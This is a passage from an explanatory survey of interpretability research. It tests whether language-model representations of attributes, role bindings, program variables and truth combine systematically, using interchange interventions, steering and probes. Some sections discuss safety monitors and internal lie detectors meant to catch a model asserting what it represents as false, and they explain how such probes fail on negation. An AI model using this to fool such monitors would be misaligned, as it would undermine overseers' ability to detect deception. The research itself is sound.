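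It would be a mistake to demand that structure, however. The theorem is about classifiers that are retrained on many different subsets and must all agree exactly, but a language model's own readout comes from a single training process. Uselis and colleagues mention this mismatch as a limitation for vision models too. They count non-linear layers as part of the encoder, so the result applies to the layer just before the linear readout. But researchers usually intervene in the middle layers, and later layers might separate directions that overlap there.

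Another problem is that a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for at most 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions, and a language model may well represent more variables than that. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by making the features nearly orthogonal. A transformer also has a separate hidden state for each token, so two variables can share a direction without interfering if they are stored at different tokens. It therefore makes more sense to require low overlap only between variables that a model uses together.

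Many of the vision models label new combinations well even though the additive part explains only about half of the variation in their embeddings, which is evidence against an exact requirement. Overlap is worth measuring because it can be a sign of interference, but the combination condition is about outputs, so researchers have to test it by intervening.

### Changing one attribute of a city

Most tests of interference in language models change one variable and check whether others stay the same. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made this a standard measurement. It contains cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. The attributes for its 3,552 cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

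To test a feature for "continent", researchers save its value while the model reads a sentence about Tokyo, then copy it into runs on two prompts about Paris. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The first prompt counts toward the Cause score, the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the right value. The second counts toward the Iso score, the share that leave the other attributes alone. The final score is the average of the two.

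A feature that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso. Copying the entire hidden state scores about 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, because it changes all of Paris's attributes to Tokyo's. Both average about 0.5, so only an average well above that is meaningful.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding features in Llama2-7B, an older open model. The best was a version of distributed alignment search trained to change the right attribute while leaving the others unchanged. *RAVEL* tests each feature either on new cities or in new sentences, which guards against overfitting, although the tests still draw on the same kinds of facts.

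The benchmark *MIB* (2025) later applied this design to a Llama and a Gemma model. Copying the whole hidden state failed to isolate a city's attributes, while distributed alignment search did much better in the middle layers. Another benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), adapted the design to test sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For comparison, *SAEBench* also included the supervised search with both goals, which scored 0.87.

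A successful swap creates a new combination, since no real city is in Asia and has France's other attributes. But researchers change one feature at a time and test one attribute per prompt. The scores therefore measure interference, but not how a model behaves when it has to use two altered variables together.

The Iso score also assumes that the attributes should be separate. A city's country nearly always determines its continent. If a model stores only the country and works out the continent from it, then changing France to Japan should also change Europe to Asia, and the Iso score would wrongly count this as interference. Huang and colleagues recognize that some attributes may be impossible to separate, and regard this as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge. Before running such a test, researchers should say which variables affect which others in their high-level causal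 model, so that they can distinguish interference from an expected effect.

### Steering two concepts together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, took the next step and changed two features in the same run. They used a simple grammar to generate hundreds of thousands of sentences with four labelled concepts:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
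- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other.

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, with positive sentiment and a science theme. Mueller and colleagues wrote the grammar, so they could also choose how often two concepts occurred together, for example by making most science sentences positive.

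They trained sparse autoencoders on hidden states from two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features looked well separated by the usual measures. Most carried information about only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and probes generally needed at least ten of them to work well.

Steering gave a different picture. For each concept value, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues picked the feature with the largest estimated effect and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Then they used probes on the final layer to see which concepts had changed. They defined a feature's selectivity as

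selectivity = change in the target concept / total change in all the other concepts

where the other concepts have seven to nine possible values between them. The table gives results from the paper's 2025 preprint for autoencoders trained on weakly correlated concepts. The last column shows how well the sum of two separate steering effects predicted the effect of steering both features together, using the lowest R² for each type.

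| Type of autoencoder | Selectivity in Pythia-70M, average (best) | Selectivity in Gemma-2-2B, average (best) | R² for joint steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.93 |
| Top-K | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.98 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) | 1.00 |

An average selectivity of 0.3 means that the side effects together are more than three times as large as the intended effect, but they are spread over many values. A feature that moved every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14, so a typical feature moved its target perhaps two or three times as much as any one unrelated value. This is still far from changing only one variable. Making the concepts more strongly correlated in the training data did not change the overall pattern much.

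Steering two features together, though, had almost exactly the effect one would expect from adding their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint and reserve "independent" for features that don't affect each other's concepts at all. Most of their features were disjoint but not independent.

If effects add up, researchers may be able to cancel the interference. Suppose one dose of feature f raises a model's score for positive sentiment by 3 and its score for past tense by 1, while one dose of feature g raises them by 1 and 2. Two doses of f and minus one dose of g would raise positive sentiment by 5 and leave tense unchanged. This requires each effect to be proportional to the dose, including negative doses. Additivity between two positive doses doesn't establish that proportionality, which falls under the range condition.

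The experiment has some weaknesses. Setting a feature to five times its highest value pushes it far outside its normal range, so some of the side effects may come from unnatural activity instead of from how the model represents tense or sentiment. The sentences are also formulaic, and the researchers judged the results using probes on the final layer instead of the models' written output.

Adding function vectors is another way to test combinations. A function vector is a pattern that researchers extract while a model does a task from examples, and that makes the model do the same task in other contexts. Eric Todd and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding such vectors can, to some extent, make a model carry out a new combined task. Suppose a vector is the sum of one part for what to do and another for which item in a list to use. The vector for naming the capital of the last country would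 then follow from three others:

(capital, first) + (copy, last) − (copy, first) = (capital, last)

This is the same additive structure that Uselis and colleagues' theorem requires of embeddings. It also makes a good test of the combination condition, because researchers can build the fourth vector without running the model on the fourth task.

### Is the variable or the method at fault?

Steering sentiment may also change tense even if the model has a separate variable for sentiment. There are at least three possible reasons: the chosen feature may be a mixture of several variables, the dose may be too large, or the model may have learned a real dependence between the concepts. For example, if fantasy stories contain more villains than news reports do, a model trained on ordinary text may have learned to link genre with sentiment, and steering towards fantasy should then affect sentiment.

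The available evidence suggests that apparent entanglement often comes from the method. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, each probe on the final layer identified its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others, so the information was separable there. In *MIB*, the same hidden states looked much more entangled when researchers copied them whole than when they used a trained search. Mueller and colleagues also found that supervised probes recovered the concepts considerably better than sparse autoencoders did. Someone who already knows which variables to look for should probably use a supervised method, with held-out data to catch overfitting.

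But this defence protects only the general claim that the model has such a variable somewhere. Suppose a researcher claims that one particular feature is the model's variable for sentiment. If setting that feature to ordinary values also changes the tense, and sentiment shouldn't affect tense in the high-level causal model, the claim is wrong even if someone later finds a better feature.

The general claim can fail too. Suppose the high-level causal model has no link between sentiment and tense, and researchers search for an intervention trained to change sentiment but not tense. If the result changes sentiment but still disturbs tense, on held-out sentences and at ordinary strengths, the simplest explanation is that the network doesn't store the two separately at that layer. Researchers could look in another layer, or replace the two variables with a single one whose values are pairs, such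 as "positive and past". That model may fit the network better, but it makes no predictions about untested pairs.

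## Binding values to roles

In "John loves Mary", either name could fill either role, so a network that has detected John, Mary and loving must also represent who loves whom. Researchers call this the binding problem. It doesn't arise for tense and sentiment, because "past" can only be the tense and "positive" can only be the sentiment. Vegner and colleagues describe a disagreement about the problem. Klaus Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that neural networks lack human-level compositional generalization because they can't solve it, while Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that existing language models can already encode and process symbols.

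### Why a list of concepts loses the roles

Suppose a network represents John as (1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors for the people in it:

John loves Mary: (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)
Mary loves John: (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

Adding a vector for "loves" doesn't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", because both sentences contain it. Adding vectors for the two roles doesn't either, since John + lover + Mary + loved equals Mary + lover + John + loved. No later layer could compute who loves whom from this sum.

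In the scheme that Fodor and McLaughlin attacked, Smolensky took the tensor product of each person's vector and a role vector before adding the results. Let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of the one loved be (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of the person's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives a two-by-two matrix. In the table below, a slash starts a new row of the matrix.

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
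|---|---|---|
| Person × lover | [1 0 / 0 0] | [0 0 / 1 0] |
| Person × loved | [0 0 / 0 1] | [0 1 / 0 0] |
| Sum | [1 0 / 0 1] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

The two sentences now have different representations. To find the lover, the network multiplies the matrix by the lover's role vector, which picks out the first column. That gives (1, 0), or John, for "John loves Mary" and (0, 1), or Mary, for "Mary loves John".

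With these simple vectors, each cell of the matrix is a feature like Hinton's "John-agent", which Fodor and Pylyshyn considered unrelated to "John-patient". But one rule produces the pattern for any person in any role. If Jane's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the rule gives her the pattern [0.6 0 / 0.8 0] as lover and [0 0.6 / 0 0.8] as the one loved.

The rule also predicts the effects of interventions. To replace the person in a role, a researcher adds (new person − old person) × role. Replacing John with Mary as the lover in "John loves Mary" gives [0 0 / 1 1], meaning Mary loves herself. Replacing Mary with John as the one loved then gives [0 1 / 1 0], the matrix for "Mary loves John". The order of the two changes doesn't matter, and the formula also covers untested pairs. A network that stored its representations this way and read them correctly would meet the combination condition.

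Overlapping roles cause interference, as overlapping directions do. If the role of the one loved were (0.6, 0.8), reading the lover from "John loves Mary" would give (1, 0.6), a mixture of John and Mary. The matrices are also large. The product of two vectors with 64 numbers each has 4,096 numbers, as many as the whole hidden state of a model like Olmo-3-7B.

### Reading roles from hidden states

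Losing the roles matters for safety monitoring, because a list of concepts that includes "model", "user" and "deceive" doesn't show who intends to deceive whom. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a "verbalizable workspace", a small part of a language model's hidden state that researchers can translate into a list of words. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this workspace also contains the roles.

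The experiments used three open models with 12 to 27 billion weights. The test sentences varied role and word order separately, as in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". At the last token of a sentence, linear probes on the full hidden state identified the role correctly about 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Probes on the workspace were correct 57 to 59 percent of the time, slightly less often than probes on random subspaces of the same size. Non-linear probes didn't close the gap.

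The probes that reached 98 percent accuracy were trained and tested on the same pairs of people, which makes the result less impressive. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on some pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on another, accuracy at the last token fell to 28 percent, which is below chance and which they attribute to the probing setup. At the token for the person, probes on the full hidden state reached 59 to 64 percent on new pairs. The models clearly encode who did what, but these results are only weak evidence for a single "agent" direction that works for everyone.

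The interventions gave mixed results. Steering along a fitted role direction changed whom two of the models named as the agent. But it changed the difference between sentences with opposite roles no more than steering along an absent person's direction did. A separate check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. Erasing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token reduced one model's accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent, without harming its answers about professions as much. The workspace therefore seems to matter for roles in at least one model, even though probes can barely read roles from it.

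### Binding vectors

Transformers can avoid part of Smolensky's problem because they keep a separate hidden state for each token. A model can add one tag to "John" and a matching tag to whatever goes with John, and the tags won't get mixed up with those at other tokens.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags in language models of the time. In their main task, a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the hidden states take this form:

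Alice + name tag 1, France + country tag 1
Bob + name tag 2, Thailand + country tag 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt call these tags binding IDs. They estimated the difference between country tags 1 and 2 by averaging over 500 samples to cancel out the countries' identities. They then added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the names. If the hypothesis is right, swapping only one set of tags should make the model output that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both should restore the original answers.

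The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that matched the text:

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The last row is the most informative, because the hypothesis predicts that two changes that each reverse the answers will cancel out. In this small setting, the tags do well on the combination condition, though with only two people there are few possible pairings.

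Feng and Steinhardt also built new tags in LLaMA-13B by adding and subtracting multiples of the ones they had measured. The new tags worked when those for the two people were far enough apart, but accuracy fell to about 50 percent when they were close. This test goes beyond the localization data, as the range condition requires. It is easier than setting a number to 8, which has to produce one exact answer, because a new tag only has to differ from the other tags.

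Tags from one task often worked in another. With three people, tags measured on the same task gave 88 percent accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent, and tags from a task about longer biographies gave 47 percent, where chance is 33 percent. The interventions worked better in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so a model whose tags transfer between several tasks may still bind in other ways.

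### What happens in longer lists

Many early studies of binding used only two or three pairs. A common view was that a model finds an answer by its position. On this view, a model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and is asked "Who loves pie?" locates the second clause and retrieves the name there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this view on lists of up to 20 clauses, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

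They compared three mechanisms. A model could use the clause's position, it could look for the clause that contains the word in the question, or it could follow a pointer to the answer word itself. They call the last two mechanisms lexical and reflexive. Ordinary questions can't separate them because all three give the right answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts like this:

| | Base text | Source text |
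|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's hidden state from the source run into the base run, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the hidden state carries a position, the model should now answer "jam", which is in the second clause of the base text. If it carries the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

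In lists of 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the one that position predicted. In the two models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested on lists of 3 to 20 clauses, position became steadily less reliable in the middle as the list grew. The other mechanisms don't fully explain this, because when the researchers removed the words those mechanisms would retrieve, the model relied on position alone and its answers were still scattered around the right clause.

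Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a high-level causal model that combines all three mechanisms. It gives clause i the score

score(i) = position term, a bell curve centred on clause P
+ lexical term, if i = L
+ reflexive term, if i = R

where P, L and R are the clauses that the three mechanisms pick out. The researchers fitted the model to 70 percent of the 8,000 possible combinations of P, L and R, and used half of the rest for the final test. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, it scored about 0.95 against a small Gemma model. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every clause as equally likely.

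This comes close to meeting the combination condition, because the test used new combinations of three variables. However, the researchers made each combination by copying one whole hidden state, so they never set the three variables separately. The study also shows why the range condition matters. Someone who found a position variable in lists of three clauses and assumed it worked throughout longer lists would be wrong about the middle, although the same variable still works at clause 20. Whether it works seems to depend on the clause's distance from the ends of the list rather than on the clause's number.

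*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also distinguishes order from word identity in binding. It tests interventions on the order subspace with query words not used to find it, which helps rule out a feature that works only for a few familiar words.

Longer texts can also state several facts about each person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. The model must then track both the person and the relation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied two open models with about 8 billion weights and found that the hidden states of the answer words form a rough grid. One direction of the grid gives the order in which the text introduced the person, and the other gives the order of the relation.

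Dai and colleagues moved the hidden state of an answer word, such as "Berlin", towards 10,000 points in this plane. The model gave "Berlin" its highest scores when the hidden state was in the cell for the right person and relation. Changing one index by one step lowered the original answer's score and raised the predicted answer's score. Changing the hidden state along random directions had little or no effect.

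A grid like this works well for testing the combination condition because researchers can set its two coordinates separately. But Dai and colleagues used every cell to find the plane. A stricter test would find the plane without one cell, such as the second person with the second relation, and check whether steering into that cell gives the right answer.

### Following variables in a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights from scratch, so they knew which combinations it had seen. The model read a program and had to work out the value of a variable. For example, if the program were b = 8, q = b, z = q, the value of z would be 8. The actual programs had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and the answer was up to four steps away.

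The model first guessed numbers and was correct about 12 percent of the time. It then learned to pick the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent. Finally, it learned to follow the chain of assignments and exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy on new programs. Wu and colleagues traced the number along the chain, one assignment at a time, by copying activity from programs with a different starting number.

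They then looked for separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. Swapping ten directions changed the number as predicted 92 percent of the time, and swapping 26 others changed the variable name as predicted 87 percent of the time. But linear probes recovered the values of all the variables after a given line in fewer than 9 percent of cases. The model seems to pass along the information it needs instead of storing a full table of variables, so failing to find such a table would not have shown that the model lacks variable binding.

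The model's behaviour was quite systematic. Leaving a tenth of the variable–number pairs out of training barely affected its accuracy. It also handled chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on one of the first two lines. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell on longer chains and on programs much shorter or longer than those in training. The model still used its old first-line shortcut in these cases. On programs of the usual length, the shortcut and following the chain both give the right answer, so ordinary accuracy would not reveal which one the model used.

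Wu and colleagues excluded programs with the answer on the first line when they searched for the subspaces. The subspaces therefore describe how the model follows a chain, not how it uses the shortcut. They also swapped numbers and names separately, and their tests on new pairs and longer chains measured only behaviour, so their work doesn't fully test either the range condition or the combination condition.

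The variety of the training data can determine whether a network develops a role variable at all. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to infer from one example whether the third token repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). They then edited the activity at the example's third token by subtracting the average activity for one role and adding the average for the other. Networks trained with 100 different tokens and two rules could solve new problems, but the edit switched their answer to the other rule only 5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for networks trained with ten rules. Networks can therefore solve new problems with or without a role variable that researchers can set this way.

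### The BOUNDED-RS protocol

Each of these studies uses its own test and criterion for success, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) proposes a common procedure, BOUNDED-RS. Researchers declare an explanation of some systematic behaviour, run a fixed set of tests on it, and reach one of four verdicts.

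Cao and Wang tried the protocol on networks that translate sentences into logical forms such as help(agent=freya, theme=kira), where the theme is the person being helped. They built 96 matched sets of seven sentences. Each set contains an easy version of a sentence and a target version with the same meaning, which may be in the passive or contain a relative clause. The other five sentences replace the agent, replace the theme, replace both, swap the agent and theme, or swap the adjectives that describe them.

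The protocol then works as follows:

1. Check that the network behaves systematically. Correct behaviour carries at most 4 percent of the weight in the verdict, so it can't establish that the network uses a representation.
2. Test whether the proposed signal is readable from the hidden states, and compare this with how well the position of a word alone can be read.
3. Copy the signal between matched sentences and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is the interchange test.
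4. Remove or weaken the signal and check whether this damages the relevant part of the output more than the rest.
5. Copy the signal from the easy sentence into the harder one with the same meaning, and check whether this repairs the output.
6. Compare each effect with the strongest matched control, such as copying the signal for the wrong role, shuffling the signal, or boosting the decoder in general.
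7. Check that the altered hidden states look natural and that the effects appear in the sentences where the explanation predicts them.

A formula puts different measurements on a common scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − τ) / s))

Here x is the measurement, τ is the boundary between weak and strong evidence, and s controls how quickly the score changes near that boundary. When x is the effect of an interchange minus the effect of its strongest control, τ is 0.245 and s is 0.05. In one matched set, the interchange had an effect of 0.512 and the strongest control had an effect of 0.181. The difference of 0.331 gives a score of about 0.85.

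Cao and Wang set the boundaries using networks built to have a known status, before they looked at the network they wanted to judge. The possible verdicts are:

| Verdict | When the protocol gives it |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The tests don't support the signal or its use. |
| Present-only | The signal is readable, but there isn't enough evidence that the network uses it. |
| Causal-use | The signal is readable, the interventions beat their controls, and the results pass the validity checks. |
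| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete or conflicting, or two verdicts are too close. |

### Binding and geometry on trial

Cao and Wang applied the protocol to T5-small, an older, fairly small language model. They trained it further on 64 of the matched sets and kept 32 for testing. The model translated every test sentence correctly, including passive sentences with a relative clause, a combination that did not appear in training.

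They tested two explanations of this success. One, the binding explanation, is that the network keeps a signal for which person fills which role. Its verdict was "causal-use". Interchanges beat their strongest control by 0.337 on average (95 percent interval 0.301 to 0.371), and the removal and repair tests also supported it. The verdict was the same in all five training runs and in a larger T5 model. On sentences from another synthetic benchmark, it was "causal-use" in two of three runs and "undetermined" in the third.

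The geometric explanation is that the network relies on structure that is spread across its activity and not tied to a signal for each role. An example of such structure is information about a relation that passes from one output step to the next. This explanation received the verdict "unsupported" because none of the 36 candidate structures passed the search.

This negative result is limited in scope. Cao and Wang started with 12 candidates of each of three types, but dropped two types early because too few of their candidates stood out. Only the structures that link output steps went on to the main causal test. The search found such a structure in all three networks where the researchers had planted one, so it can detect that type. But they did not run this check for the other two types, and the search excluded several kinds of structure, including non-linear ones. Before the search, two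 fully trained networks had also received the label "causal-use" for geometric interventions that didn't isolate a particular structure. The network might therefore use both binding and some geometric structure that the search did not cover.

The protocol's best result concerns false positives. Cao and Wang assembled 41 cases in which they knew by construction whether the network used a signal, and it did in seven.

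| Rule for concluding that a network uses a signal | False verdicts in 34 non-causal cases |
|---|---|
| The signal is readable | 13 |
| An intervention works, without the validity checks | 7 |
| The full protocol | 1 |

All three rules identified the seven causal cases. The full protocol was inconclusive in six of the 34 non-causal cases. These results are good evidence that the extra checks help, but with so few non-causal cases, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 15 percent. The rate may also differ for networks that weren't built to have a known answer.

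"Present-only" is the protocol's least reliable verdict. On new control networks, the protocol was correct on only one of two present-only cases for binding and one of three for geometry. In the binding error, it labeled a signal "causal-use" when the signal was supposed to be only readable, which is the mistake the protocol is meant to prevent. Cao and Wang also tested only T5 models, on synthetic sentences. Large language models and natural text could produce more borderline cases.

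### Does BOUNDED-RS test the range and combination conditions?

A verdict of "causal-use" covers most of Harding's criteria. It means that the signal carries information about roles, that the network uses the signal, and that an interchange can make the signal misrepresent the sentence. The verdict doesn't establish that the signal works for every person and in every pairing.

Names have no order, so researchers can't extend a line through them as they can extend a number line from 5 to 8. The closest equivalent of the range condition is to set a role to a person whose name wasn't used to find the signal. BOUNDED-RS doesn't require this. Its interchanges copy activity from matched sentences, so they also don't test whether a rule can build the activity pattern for an untested name.

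The protocol gets closer to the combination condition. Its matched sets put the same people in opposite roles, and the test sentences include a new combination of grammatical structures. But that combination tests behaviour, and BOUNDED-RS doesn't require researchers to set the agent and the theme independently, so a signal that stores whole pairs, such as "Freya helps Kira", could pass an interchange that copies both people together.

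The protocol also has a weaker criterion for success than the range and combination conditions, which require the exact output that the high-level causal model predicts. BOUNDED-RS requires only an effect clearly larger than the controls' effects. In the matched set with an interchange effect of 0.512, much of the predicted change may not have occurred.

Researchers could add both conditions without changing the rest of the protocol. They would leave some names and some agent–theme pairs out of every step used to find the signal. They would then copy the agent from one sentence and the theme from another into a third sentence to create one of the omitted pairs, and count how often the network produces exactly the right logical form.

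## Directions for truth under negation and other logical operators

Researchers hope to build lie detectors on language models' representations of truth, so a mistake about those representations could do real harm, unlike a mistake about how a small translation model stores agents and themes. A detector would read a "truth direction" while the model makes a statement, and raise an alarm if the model asserts something it represents as false. If the direction tracks something else, such as whether a statement sounds familiar, the detector will miss lies and flag honest statements.

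### Why truth has to combine

Truth also comes with unusually clear rules for combination:

- "Not A" is true exactly when A is false.
- "A and B" is true when both parts are true.
- "A or B" is true when at least one part is true.

The rule for "if A, then B" is disputed. In elementary logic, the sentence is false only when A is true and B is false, but on some accounts it is neither true nor false when A is false.

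A lie detector needs to handle negation, because a model under suspicion will often make denials such as "I did not delete the file". A detector that ignores "not" would treat an honest denial as a lie and a false denial as honest.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet, to a reasonable degree, to count as a belief. The last column shows how each standard relates to the range and combination conditions.

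| Standard | Requirement | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about facts the model should know. | Neither (it matches Harding's information criterion) |
| Coherence | It respects logic or probability, covers logical combinations of sentences, and survives rephrasing. | Combination condition |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across different subjects. | Range condition |
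| Use | The model uses it, in the way one would use a belief, to produce its output. | Both, since both concern interventions |

The range condition applies only loosely to truth. Truth has only two values, and the localization data contain both, so researchers can't set a new value and can only change which statements they intervene on. For example, they could find the direction with statements about cities and then use it to make the model treat a statement about chemistry as false.

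The combination condition is also stricter than coherence, which researchers can check just by reading a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If researchers set the first part to false, the model should treat the whole sentence as false. If "or" replaces "and", the model should still treat the sentence as true after the same change.

### Early probes and the word "not"

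In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, and the probes did well on topics they hadn't been trained on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for three late layers of LLaMA 30b, a large open model at the time, and tested them on negated statements.

| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy |
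|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, on other topics | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Affirmative, on other topics | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Affirmative, on all topics, plus 550 negated statements about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |

The probes in the last row had been trained on the affirmative versions of the facts and on other sentences with "not", yet they did little better than chance.

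Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that doesn't need labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The probes met this requirement almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

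The first method relied only on accuracy and the second only on a form of coherence, and many properties other than truth can pass either test. For example, a probe for "true and contains no negation" would be perfectly accurate on data like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a probe for "true and commonly believed" could give coherent probabilities for every sentence.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

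In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also tested whether models use a truth direction. They wrote simple statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish words, including versions with "not", "and" and "or". They computed the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones.

To test a direction, they gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is:" and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. Then they added or subtracted the direction in the hidden states around the end of the statement. A score of 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for the model with 13 billion weights:

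| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first row is good evidence for use and some evidence for uniformity, because a direction found with cities worked on Spanish words. The direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, classified the Spanish statements about as well but had much less effect on the model's answers.

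The last row is a problem because its training texts were neither true nor false, and differed only in whether their last word was likely. The direction may have worked because true Spanish translations also tend to be likely text, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and likelihood in the largest model. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because "meat" is a likely next word after "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean" but would make the statement false. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would therefore help separate truth from likelihood, but the experiment used only affirmative ones.

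### Two directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark noticed that the direction separating true from false statements depended on the layer. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and in still later layers they aligned. They suggested that the hidden state might represent both truth and a second feature, such as how closely two things are associated, which is the same for Paris and France whether or not the sentence contains "not".

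Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a precise account in 2024. In a simplified form, the part of the hidden state that depends on truth is

h = t·g + t·p·q

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and q are perpendicular vectors. Movement along g depends only on truth. Movement along q depends on t·p, which is the truth value the sentence would have without its "not". For "Paris is not in France", both t and p are −1, so t·p is 1.

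A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two, because p is always 1, and it learns the direction g + q. On a negated statement, its reading is

(g + q) · (t·g − t·q) = t(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

If q is longer than g, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If q and g are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. If g is longer, the probe classifies negated statements correctly. This reproduces the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw.

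Including negated statements in the training data let Bürger and colleagues estimate g separately. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, their classifier was 94 percent accurate on simple statements. In realistic scenarios, it correctly classified 95 percent of a model's own lies and honest answers, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression. A reader asked whether g might be a combination of several features, and the reply was that nobody could rule this out without testing many more kinds of text.

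Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between g and q shifts as a model processes a sentence. They trained probes at every layer of four models and reported AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but did well in the middle layers.

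The formula predicts this. At layer 7, the polarity direction q explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and g about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers g explained more than q. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the computation rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise finds that a direction separating "Y" from "not Y" appears in early layers and that later layers contribute little to negation.

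### No truth variable, or a mixture?

A probe might fail on negated statements because the model has no variable for truth, only narrower ones such as "this city goes with this country". Or the model might have a truth variable, but the probe found a mixture of that variable and something else.

For simple facts, the evidence favours a mixture. The early probes scored well below chance on negated statements. If the hidden states had contained no information about the truth of those statements, the scores would have been near chance, so the probes were using real information but with true and false reversed. The middle-layer results are stronger evidence, because those probes worked on negated statements without being trained on any. Bürger and colleagues added negated examples to the training data, which is less conclusive because a probe could then combine two unrelated variables into something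 that looks like truth.

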